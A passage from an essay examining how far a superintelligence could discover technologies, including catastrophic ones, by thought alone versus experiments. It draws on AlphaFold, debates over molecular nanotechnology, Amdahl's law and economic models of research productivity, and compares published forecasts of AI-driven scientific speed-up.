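AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 examples that experimenters had measured over five decades, rather than deriving them from quantum mechanics. The managers of the archive that holds these structures estimate that replacing the collection would cost about $20 billion. The system also compares related proteins from many species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably in contact. Its success is strong evidence that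 proving a problem NP-hard doesn't rule out AI solving it, but much weaker evidence that AI could do so by reasoning alone.

Nielsen suggests that systems like this may already be discovering new principles of protein design without their creators' knowledge. That is possible, but later studies suggest that such systems often rely on resemblance to known examples. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems, which predict how proteins fit together with other molecules. They altered proteins on the computer so that a molecule's usual binding site could no longer hold it, but the systems often still put the molecule there. The same year, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested this kind of system on about 2,600 newer structures and found that accuracy fell sharply when a case differed from those used in training.

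Some proteins also switch between two shapes, and AlphaFold often predicts only one. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues examined seven such proteins that were probably absent from its training data, and found that it predicted both shapes for only one protein.

Knowing a protein's correct shape may not be enough to tell what it does. Most of the minimal cell's unexplained genes stayed unexplained after biologists had predicted shapes to work with. AlphaFold has made one important step in biology much easier, but predicting how a molecule will affect a whole cell, let alone a whole body, is a much larger problem, and there is no collection of measurements for it comparable to the one AlphaFold was trained on.

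### Which hazards could thought alone reach?

Reasoning alone could go furthest in mathematics and computing, where the rules are completely known, a computer can test an idea at once, and AI systems have already produced new results. For example, a fast way to factor large numbers would break much of today's encryption. In 1994 Peter Shor discovered a method that would work on a large quantum computer. The US standards agency published replacement encryption methods in 2024, before anyone had built such a computer. But nobody has proved that ordinary computers lack a fast method. Suddenly discovering one could cause enormous economic damage, though it is hard to see how it could end civilisation by itself.

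A superintelligence could probably produce nearly complete designs for many machines, including weapons, that are made from well-understood parts, with little testing. But such machines tend to need factories, skilled workers or scarce materials, so a small group is less likely to be able to build them cheaply.

In chemistry and materials science, calculation could probably identify many promising candidates and rule out many more. It would be least reliable where electrons interact strongly, or where the result depends on a small difference between large quantities. Physicists have studied high-temperature superconductors in theory and experiment since their discovery in 1986, but still can't reliably design better ones. For materials like these, reasoning could narrow the search, but someone would still have to make and test the candidates.

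Reasoning from physical laws is least useful in biology, because so much depends on evolutionary history. This is somewhat reassuring, since living things can multiply, which makes them a plausible basis for a cheap, catastrophic technology. But a superintelligence would also have everything biologists have published, and AlphaFold shows how much a system can learn from a large enough collection of measurements. Nobody knows how many other biological problems would become manageable this way.

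## What would still need experiments, and how many?

To explain the experimental barrier, Nielsen argues that even with a perfect theory of everything and infinite computing power, our medicine would be surprisingly limited. What a human body is like depends on how life began, how our ancestors evolved, who our parents were and where we grew up, so we would still have to examine real bodies. For example, a physicist with unlimited computing power could in principle calculate the shape of any protein, but would have to study human cells to learn which proteins they make.

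He accepts, with some reservations, that such a calculation might show that DNA and the ribosome (the cell structure that builds proteins) are possible. But it would presumably also show many other ways life could work, and it could not identify which one humans use.

The genetic code shows how reasoning without experiments can go wrong. Cells read genetic instructions in groups of three letters, and most groups stand for an amino acid. An alphabet of four letters gives 64 groups, but cells mostly use only 20 amino acids, and in the 1950s nobody knew why. In 1957 Francis Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed an elegant answer. They suggested that a group straddling two neighbouring ones never has a meaning, so cells can read only the intended groups. Groups such as AAA would then be unusable, which leaves 60. Of any three groups that are rotations of one another, such as ABC, BCA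 and CAB, only one could have a meaning, which leaves exactly 20. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei found that a message made of one repeated letter produces a chain of one amino acid, which the theory had ruled out. The real code uses several groups for most amino acids, in a pattern that may be partly an accident.

Nielsen points out that people are still finding whole systems in the body. In 2015 two teams reported lymphatic vessels in the membranes around the brain, which most textbooks said did not exist. He makes the same argument about climate science, psychology and astrophysics. It applies even to simple materials, since an engineer with a perfect theory of silicon could not predict how a particular block behaves without knowing its impurities.

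But a contingent fact stops being an obstacle once someone has recorded it. Any system with access to the published literature already has the genetic code and the human genome. Nielsen also allows that a sufficiently intelligent system might need far fewer observations than people do, as Sherlock Holmes infers a great deal from very little evidence. How far intelligence could reduce the need for observations is one of the main disagreements about superintelligence.

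### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks a superintelligence could learn a great deal from very little data. He argues this through a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern timed for observers on Earth. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and four million bits. Scientists decide that the bits form a picture of another universe, and they have ten years to study it before the next picture comes. By then they have two leading theories of what the first picture shows, and the start of the second is enough to choose between them. After a few more pictures they understand much of the other universe's physics. The senders are slow and not very clever, and they never realise how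 much the humans have learned. The humans eventually outwit them, after three days of the senders' time and half a billion years of their own.

The humans stand for a superintelligence and the senders for us. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein did not come close to using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple and would be seriously considering it, though perhaps not as its favourite hypothesis.

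He accepts that one more bit of data, equivalent to the answer to one yes-or-no question, cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But this limit is very high, since four million bits could in principle pick out one possibility from 2 to the power of four million.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 that a few frames of video would fit far too many theories. Two apples falling side by side drop at the same rate and don't move noticeably towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's idea that masses attract. They do attract, but for two small apples half a metre apart, a gentle breeze pushes on each one several billion times harder. The downward motion could also have other causes. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating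 spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. To measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

More video would hardly help, because the two-thousandth frame of a falling apple adds almost no information to the earlier ones. titotal's essay also includes pictures of an apple and a field of grass. Near the end, titotal reveals that both were generated by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

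Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than the one titotal attacks, since thinking of a theory is much easier than having good reason to believe it. For example, Einstein realised in 1907 that someone in a closed box could not tell steady acceleration from gravity, which led him towards general relativity. A superintelligence might follow the same path after watching a video of a falling apple, but the video would give it no reason to prefer the result to Newton's simpler theory. For that it would need something like the orbit of Mercury, which turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Titotal's point matters more for building anything, because a device has to work in the actual world, not just in a possible world that fits the data.

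*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI system can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. Such a test could help settle the dispute, as long as the system had seen all the earlier evidence and nothing written after the discovery.

titotal acknowledges that a real superintelligence would start with much more than three frames. But Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most tasks the data a system needs do not exist until someone attempts the task. What has been written down is mostly description and advice, so learning from it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently doesn't help when there is nothing relevant to learn from. Reed says he is partly guessing about what data AI companies have, and his best examples come from business, politics and war, where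 the outcome depends on what other people decide. In science, the argument applies to some data more than others. Databases of genomes and protein structures are direct records of nature, but journals seldom publish failed experiments or the small adjustments that made a successful one work.

### Fewer and better experiments

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take up the objection in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to their book. They agree that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but they think the wait would be much shorter than most people expect. A superintelligence might notice that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It might run many tests at once that are easy to do but unreliable. It could also combine several questions in one complicated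 experiment, if untangling the results took less effort than running separate ones. Sometimes it could skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is right. Engineers did this in 1977 with an early GPS test satellite. It carried a correction for relativity that they could switch on if the clock needed it, and the clock did need it.

The Wright brothers' wind tunnel is an example of a quicker test. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had expected from the published tables. They made a wooden box with a fan at one end and tested as many as 200 small wing shapes in it before the end of the year, instead of building one glider after another. Their next glider flew far better.

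Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity to show that old data can be enough. Astronomers photographed starlight bending around the Sun in 1919, but careful physicists already had good reason to believe Einstein's theory because it explained Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares say the 1919 test came eight years after the theory, which is right only if we count from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far the light should bend. His figure was half the correct one. He corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, before anyone had managed to measure the effect, so this part of the story supports their argument better than they realise. But Einstein could use Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had been timing the planet's passages across the Sun since the seventeenth century. His reasoning meant he didn't have to wait for new observations, but it didn't reduce the number of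 old ones he needed.

They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million below its expected cost of $3 billion because the researchers kept finding and removing whatever slowed them down. Most of the work took place in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. This is fair, but the project still took thirteen years, and the "finished" sequence of 2003 was missing about 8 per cent of the genome, mostly long, repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read reliably. Researchers filled nearly all of these gaps in 2022, after other people had invented machines that read much longer pieces of DNA.

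### When thinking is no longer the slow part

Computer engineers have a formula for how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. It is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

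1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Yudkowsky and Soares give an everyday example. Someone spends three hours on a shopping trip, two of them travelling on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the whole trip to 1.2 hours, which is only two and a half times faster.

Suppose thinking takes 70 per cent of the time in a research project and experiments take the rest. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the project goes about 3.3 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would be hardly any better. If the researchers also halve the time experiments take, the project goes about 6.6 times faster. To make it 100 times faster, they would have to cut the time spent on experiments to about 1/32 of the original.

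The 70 per cent is only an illustration. The true figure is close to 100 per cent in pure mathematics and very low in a study of whether a drug slows ageing, where most of the time goes on waiting for people to get older. The formula also treats *p* and *s* as independent of the experiments, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast thinker to do more thinking so that it can run fewer experiments. When a month of thought takes less than an hour, it makes sense to spend years of thought to avoid a week in the laboratory. Whether this works depends on how much the thinker can learn from each experiment.

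### Two hundred tests or 10⁶⁰

The number of experiments a search needs can vary by a far larger factor than the time each experiment takes. The usual estimate is that there are 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules. Suppose exactly one of them does what a researcher wants. If each yes-or-no test rules out half the remaining candidates, about 200 tests are enough, because 2²⁰⁰ is slightly more than 10⁶⁰. If each test rules out only one candidate, the search could take up to 10⁶⁰ tests. A laboratory that had done a trillion tests every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁰.

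Intelligence helps mostly by finding tests that each rule out many candidates. Running tests in parallel helps much less. Even an experiment as large as Keefe and Szostak's search through trillions of random proteins would have to be repeated more than 10⁴⁷ times to get through 10⁶⁰ candidates.

Physicists have sometimes found tests that rule out even more than half of the possibilities. In 1964 John Bell considered theories in which particles carry hidden instructions and no influence travels faster than light. He proved that all of these theories put the same limit on how closely measurements of two distant particles can match. Experiments from 1972 onwards showed that real particles exceed this limit, which ruled out the whole infinite family of theories, apart from some loopholes that later experiments closed.

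The chemists who looked for a catalyst to make ammonia had no theorem like Bell's. By 1912, Alwin Mittasch and his colleagues at the German company BASF had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 materials. Chemists now understand fairly well why BASF's iron catalyst works, yet most ammonia factories still use a very similar one.

The figure of 200 assumes that the tests never make mistakes. If each answer is right only 90 per cent of the time, the minimum rises to about 375 tests, and at 60 per cent it rises to nearly 7,000, which is still manageable. A researcher also seldom needs the single best candidate. If one in every 10¹¹ candidates is good enough, as with Keefe and Szostak's proteins, about 37 perfect halving tests would in principle find one. Keefe and Szostak found theirs by brute force instead.

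We don't know whether good halving tests exist for the hardest problems in biology. To eliminate half of all molecules at once, a researcher needs a rule that connects their structure to what they do in a living body, and learning that rule may take a great many experiments. The figure of 200 is therefore not an estimate of how many experiments a superintelligence would need. It shows only that the huge number of possibilities, which most people find reassuring, doesn't by itself make the search impractical.

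### The dispute over molecular machines

Writers on superintelligence have argued about these limits in most detail when discussing molecular machines. Chemists normally make a substance by mixing molecules and letting them collide at random. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed using tiny machines to hold reactive molecules and press them together at exactly the right points, which he later called mechanosynthesis. *Nanosystems* (1992) works out his idea in detail. The Nanofactory Collaboration, formed in the early 2000s to pursue it, described a factory that might fit on a desktop and turn simple fuels such as natural gas into large objects with every atom in its intended place. Such machines might also be able to copy themselves. If they could do that outside a factory, they might be a recipe for ruin.

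Drexler tried to make his calculations conservative, according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a further supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares. For example, he described computers made of sliding rods because in 1992 these were easier to analyse at that scale than electronic ones. The engineers of the first stealth aircraft also chose designs they could analyse, but they were able to build a model and test it, and Drexler was not.

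Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that the machines could never work. In 2001 he argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, he said that controlling a reaction would take "something very much like an enzyme". *grey goo is unlikely* quotes that phrase in a later round of the same argument. Smalley added that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make only the sort of things that living cells make.

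Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a larger tool holds one reactive molecule by an ordinary chemical bond and presses it against the object being built. He also pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes have no fingers. His argument was stronger on this point, and chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in solvents with hardly any water. But refuting an argument that something is impossible doesn't show that anyone can build it, and Drexler couldn't point to a working example made of diamond-like material.

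Yudkowsky and Soares point to living cells instead. Algae are solar-powered machines a few thousandths of a millimetre across that can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes assemble a huge variety of proteins from coded instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that cells fall well short of what physics allows, because evolution can't use designs whose early stages are useless. They think this is why freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all at molecular scale.

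Living things are excellent evidence that self-copying machines are possible, but weaker evidence for the stiff, dry kind Drexler proposed. Every self-copying machine we know of is made of soft molecules in water and depends on random jostling to bring its parts together. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that we could get from one kind to the other by using proteins to build the first tools, then using those tools to build stronger ones. Nobody has shown that each stage could make the next.

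We also can't tell how long something will take from evidence that it is possible. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a speck of dust if each bit took up 100 atoms. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA stores information more densely. Yudkowsky and Soares admire the prediction, and note that after more than sixty years of work by a huge industry, a modern memory card still stores only about a fifty-seventh as much in a larger space. Similarly, birds showed that flight was possible, but the Wright brothers still needed wind tunnel tests to design their aircraft.

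Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a superintelligence could develop such machines. They don't infer this from physical possibility alone. The problem also seems to them mostly a matter of thinking, and they don't expect the testing to take very long. Their critics disagree mainly about the testing.

### Would it work the first time?

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, compares molecular machines with electronics. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, because the manufacturers have already tested every chip on it and published how it behaves. Nobody has such data for the parts of a new kind of molecular machine. To get it, a superintelligence would need prototypes from an excellent laboratory and detailed reports of how each one failed. The post argues that it could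 not get this data by disguising its work as something unrelated, because the data is specific to these machines. The post takes no position on whether the machines are possible, but it argues that people who wanted to delay them could probably do so for years.

A toy calculation shows how much testing parts separately can help. Suppose a machine needs 100 new kinds of part, and the designer has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each. The chance that they all work is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about one in 170. But if the designer can test each part separately and replace the failures with designs that are just as likely to work, it will need about 105 tests on average. If the designer is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the untested machine has a 90 per cent chance of working. A superintelligence might well be that reliable about familiar materials. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent.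 That could be badly wrong here, because one false belief about how surfaces behave at this scale might make most of the parts fail.

The first reply to the post, apparently by Yudkowsky, argues that the same style of reasoning would have led people in 2008 to conclude that no superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. People did tell him that at the time, though he had argued only that a superintelligence could do it for specially chosen proteins. AlphaFold 2, which is nothing like a superintelligence, then did it for a great many natural ones. This is a good reason not to trust anyone's sense of what is too hard to predict. But it doesn't answer the critics, because AlphaFold learned from a large collection of measured structures, and they say no equivalent collection exists for molecular machines.

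Another commenter quotes a passage from *Radical Abundance* (2013) in which Drexler writes that no one calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table or pull on a sample until it breaks, then use the number to design any bridge they like. Drexler meant this as encouragement, since limited knowledge is often enough, but it also implies that someone has to test the sample. If the same is true of molecular machines, the number of experiments would depend mainly on how many kinds of part are new, and a designer could keep it fairly small by reusing a few parts. "Not in one attempt" could therefore mean a few hundred experiments or many thousands, and neither side has a good way to tell which.

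The need for experiments also protects people only until somebody has done them. Mittasch needed 6,500 tests to find the catalyst, but nobody who makes ammonia today has to repeat them. Similarly, a recipe for ruin might take a great laboratory years to discover and then be easy to follow. According to the LessWrong post, the delay it describes will probably shrink over the coming decades as robots improve, factories become more automated and other researchers fill in the missing facts for their own reasons.

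### What laboratories can build

In *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023), titotal investigated what had become of Drexler's idea. The Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to be assembling complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and selling factories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all its listed publications were theoretical. The papers were competent, and some uncovered problems with the group's own designs. In one simulation, a tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface usually took them away again, though a later paper claimed the tool would work reliably.

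Only one team attempted the experiments, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's proposals in detail but thought they deserved a test. From 2008 the team spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. Good diamond surfaces were hard to prepare, and the material was so hard that the microscope's tip kept losing its shape. Each time, the team had to move the tip to a metal sample to repair it. They had more success after switching to silicon, which is much easier to work with. A superintelligence might have foreseen some of this from the existing literature, but there wasn't much of it, because very few people had ever obtained clear images of a diamond surface.

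Researchers have since become much better at placing atoms on other materials. In 2025 a team from Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company, described a working 11-qubit processor based on phosphorus atoms that they had positioned in silicon using a scanning microscope. This work is slow and done in a vacuum with expensive equipment, and the processor cannot build anything. By the autumn of 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a machine that assembles working parts out of diamond, let alone one that copies itself.

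Progress has been faster with proteins, because designers can draw on decades of measurements and use living cells to make what they design. In 2022 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington described proteins it had designed to fit together as an axle and a rotor. The rotor could sit in several positions around the axle, but nothing drove it round in one direction. In 2025 the same laboratory reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multi-step reaction that earlier designs had trouble completing. The researchers still had to make and test many candidates to find the ones that worked, and they used the failures to improve the next round.

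## How fast could discovery go, given equipment, materials and harder problems?

Some discoveries need far more than the well-equipped laboratory the protein designers used. Nielsen's example of this resource barrier is the Higgs boson. Peter Higgs and several other theorists proposed the idea behind the particle in 1964 with little more than pencil and paper, but the theory didn't predict its mass. Making a particle takes collisions with at least as much energy as its mass represents. Physicists using an earlier collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, searched up to about 114 billion electronvolts and had found nothing conclusive when the machine closed in 2000. The Higgs was later found to have a mass equivalent to 125 billion electronvolts.

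Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider. The machine cost roughly 5 billion Swiss francs, even though it reused an earlier collider's tunnel, and *Forbes* put the cost of the whole search at about $13 billion. The two papers that announced the discovery have almost 6,000 authors between them.

Even a superintelligence would have needed someone to produce the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs, but cleverness did make the search cheaper. Precise measurements of other particles had already suggested that the Higgs was fairly light, and Nielsen credits better detectors with reducing the cost. A superintelligence might also design a smaller accelerator. In 2019 physicists at Berkeley accelerated electrons to almost 8 billion electronvolts in 20 centimetres, which would take a conventional machine hundreds of metres, though nobody can yet build a collider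 this way. A system good at making money could also buy its equipment sooner, and Nielsen jokes about starting a hedge fund to pay for accelerators.

The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, at the prices of the time, and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. More than 80 per cent of the money went on producing uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs. The uranium bomb was ready by early May 1945 except for its uranium, which took until late July, so from May onwards cleverer designers could hardly have sped it up.

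Engineers later found ways to enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity used in the 1940s, so part of the original cost came from not knowing a better method. The resource barrier is therefore partly a lack of knowledge, and a superintelligence could lower it without spending more.

### Expensive to find, cheap to follow

Nielsen's question to the oracle limits the cost of following a recipe to the teenager's $10,000, but it doesn't limit what someone else might have spent to find the recipe. Finding a recipe can cost far more than following it. One well-known estimate puts the average cost of developing a new drug at $2.6 billion, including the failures, yet a factory can make many pills for a few cents each.

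Sequencing a human genome has also become much cheaper since the $2.7 billion Human Genome Project. *Below the Surface* (2026) puts the cost of a research-grade sequence today at less than $500. This fall had a different cause, the invention of better machines. A recipe that is expensive to follow when it is discovered may become cheap a couple of decades later.

Nuclear weapons became far easier to design in the twenty years after their invention, but they stayed expensive to build. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California hired young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. Three of them worked on it, and in less than three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. They would still have needed uranium or plutonium to build it.

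The resource barrier therefore limits who can find a recipe for ruin more than who can use it. A government or large company could even pay for the discovery by accident, while looking for something useful. The barrier could only delay the discovery and keep the number of possible discoverers small. It would protect us well from a technology that needs a huge factory every time someone uses it, but such a technology isn't a recipe for ruin.

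### Are ideas getting harder to find?

How long the delay might last depends partly on whether discoveries get harder as science advances. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence. It treats the growth of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by how productive each one is. To count researchers consistently, it divides research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. An industry that spends $100 million when such a worker earns $100,000 has 1,000 "effective researchers", even if much of the money goes on equipment.

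Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to a summary by the Chicago Booth business school, the number of researchers grew almost 24-fold for maize and soybeans and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat, while yields roughly doubled. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues calculated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth at the same rate.

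The decline is not universal. The economist Matt Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the productivity of medical research sometimes held steady or rose, mostly before 1990. Other researchers repeated the company analysis for Germany and China and found a decline in both, steeper in China, but results for Japanese manufacturing industries were mixed.

Critics mainly dispute the choice of measure, which the OECD describes as central to the argument. If a cook invents one new recipe a year, the collection grows by 10 per cent when it contains 10 recipes but by 1 per cent when it contains 100, even though the cook is no less creative. Clancy replies that economists' models already allow for this by assuming that researchers get better tools as the economy grows. In those models, the better tools should be enough to keep the percentage steady, but in practice they haven't been.

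Researchers also have goals that the figures don't measure. A maize breeder may be working on drought resistance, which adds nothing to yields in a wet year. Clancy accepts this but doubts that it explains the whole decline. For maize research to be as productive as ever, the share aimed at yields would need to have fallen by 83 to 95 per cent.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It tracked the patents of US companies over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. Companies that patented more still became more productive, by about as much as before. The decline was in the growth that patents did not account for. But patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a company can file several for one invention or file some only to obstruct competitors.

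This dispute matters for hazards because a dangerous discovery need not add to economic growth. If ideas are as easy to find as ever but contribute less to growth, falling research productivity gives little reason to expect dangerous ideas to become rarer. Economic growth is also an awkward measure of research. Economists estimate technological progress as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that this remainder depends heavily on choices such as how much growth to credit to education.

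### A simple equation for progress

Ten times as many researchers rarely make progress ten times as fast, partly because they duplicate one another's work. Economists often represent this by raising effort to a power:

speed of progress = (research effort)^λ

Here effort and speed are both multiples of their present values, and λ is usually between 0 and 1. Suppose that research effort rises 1,000-fold and λ is 0.5. Progress then goes √1,000 times faster, or about 32 times, so what would have taken a century at constant effort takes a little over three years. This is before any delay for experiments. The answer changes greatly with the exponent:

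| Exponent λ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the effort | Time for a century of progress | The same with a million times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 times | 18 years | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 3 years | 5 weeks |
| 0.75 | 178 times | 7 months | 28 hours |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 5 weeks | 53 minutes |

The last column is not credible, since most experiments in biology take longer than 28 hours. The equation assumes that research consists only of thinking and that problems never get harder.

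William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a fuller version. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. Their equation is:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

*S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The last term represents problems getting harder, and β controls how quickly. The values used, 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, follow Bloom and colleagues. With these values, each doubling of technology cuts the growth produced by the same effort to about a fifth. If human research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, as it roughly has, technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year.

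To get a century of that progress in a decade, effort would have to jump about 21-fold at once and then grow by 40 per cent a year, reaching about 600 times its original level. If effort jumped 1,000-fold at once and stayed there, the same progress would take about three and a half years. The simple equation gave seven months with the same exponent, so harder problems slow progress a great deal but don't stop it.

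The evidence for the value of λ is weak. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite one study suggesting that it is above 0.5, and an argument that it should be closer to 1 for AI. The argument is that a growing profession has to recruit less able people, whereas every copy of an AI system is as able as the first. But thousands of copies of one system might be more likely than thousands of different people to have the same idea.

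### Can thought replace equipment?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider what happens if thinking multiplies but laboratories do not. They split research effort into cognitive work *C* and physical work and equipment *P*:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from American data in which labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research spending. With 1,000 times the thinking and the same laboratories, effort rises only 126-fold. If λ is 0.75 and problems don't get harder, a century of progress then takes about 2.7 years.

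The speed-up formula gives a very different answer for a project in which experiments take 30 per cent of the time. If nobody can shorten or avoid the experiments, a century of progress takes at least 30 years, however fast the thinking is. The physical share is 30 per cent in both calculations, yet one answer is more than ten times the other. This is because enough extra thought can make up for any lack of equipment in the first equation, but can't replace any equipment in the speed-up formula. The search for the Higgs was much closer to the speed-up formula. Protein structure prediction has moved towards the first equation, though only because people had already made the measurements.

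The economist Phil Trammell suggested another way the first equation could mislead. Researchers might do the tasks that can run in parallel first, until extra researchers can do almost nothing but wait for experiments that have to happen in sequence. In his version, progress depends on the logarithm of effort. For small changes in effort, this gives the same results as a power law with an exponent of 0.75. But if effort increases ten-million-fold, progress becomes about 178,000 times faster under the power law and only about 13 times faster under the logarithm. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that in this version "the case no longer seems clear", especially once problems also get harder.

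We can't tell from the historical record which version is right, because it contains nothing like the increase in question. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, effective research effort has grown only about 20-fold since 1930. The necessary data are not public even for AI research, where most experiments consist of running programs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) asks AI companies to publish how much computing power they spend on experiments, so that economists can estimate how much computing power limits automated research.

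### Why the forecasts differ

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI systems can do as much research as all human scientists, mainly because they expect AI research effort to grow so fast. When they wrote, AI companies were increasing the computing power used to train their largest models about 4.5-fold a year, and better methods were making training about three times as efficient each year. The computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. They estimated that these trends together could multiply AI research effort by 25 each year. In their cautious scenario it grows only fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They guess that physical limits might raise the increase needed for a century of progress in a decade from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far less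 than the growth in the cautious scenario.

That margin depends heavily on the power law, since Trammell's logarithm would remove most of it. They also argue that AI scientists could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments, and that companies would have a strong incentive to build more laboratories and eventually robots to run them. Average progress could be fast even if medicine and particle physics advanced little, they argue, because mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up the difference. This is a fair point about the average, but it doesn't help us predict a particular hazard, which might belong to a slow field.

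They illustrate the pace by imagining the last hundred years at ten times the speed. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. But people would also have had to build the uranium and plutonium plants ten times faster.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar figure in a different way. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thinks a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology. Because these discoveries often come from a few talented people, and some could have been made years earlier, he expects millions of expert AI systems to make them at least ten times as often.

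He also lists five things that could limit such systems:

- The outside world has its own speed, since cells and animals take time to grow.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict well.
- Laws, habits and people's consent restrict what anyone may do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these over time, though not around the laws of physics. He therefore rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that missing data would make it nearly useless. The tenfold speed-up is his informed guess, not the result of a model, and his company sells the technology. In a later essay, "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he wrote that such systems might be only a year or two away, though they could take much longer. He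 also warned that they could give a violent loner the skills of an expert virologist, which would make existing dangerous knowledge easier to use.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much slower change, with AI transforming the economy over decades. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) separates inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them, each of which has its own speed limit. For example, factories took around forty years to gain most of the benefit of electric power after it became available, because their owners had to change the layout of the buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence always brings more power, since much useful knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world, where mistakes can have serious consequences and regulators limit what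 people may try.

| Forecast | Predicted pace | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress in a decade | AI research effort multiplies by millions, and thought can partly replace equipment |
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years | A shortage of talented researchers holds back the few discoveries that matter most |
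| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades before AI transforms the economy | Organisations and real-world trials set the pace |

AI researchers have been divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked more than 2,700 of them how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically after machines could outperform people at every task. The median answer was a 20 per cent chance within two years of that point and 80 per cent within thirty.

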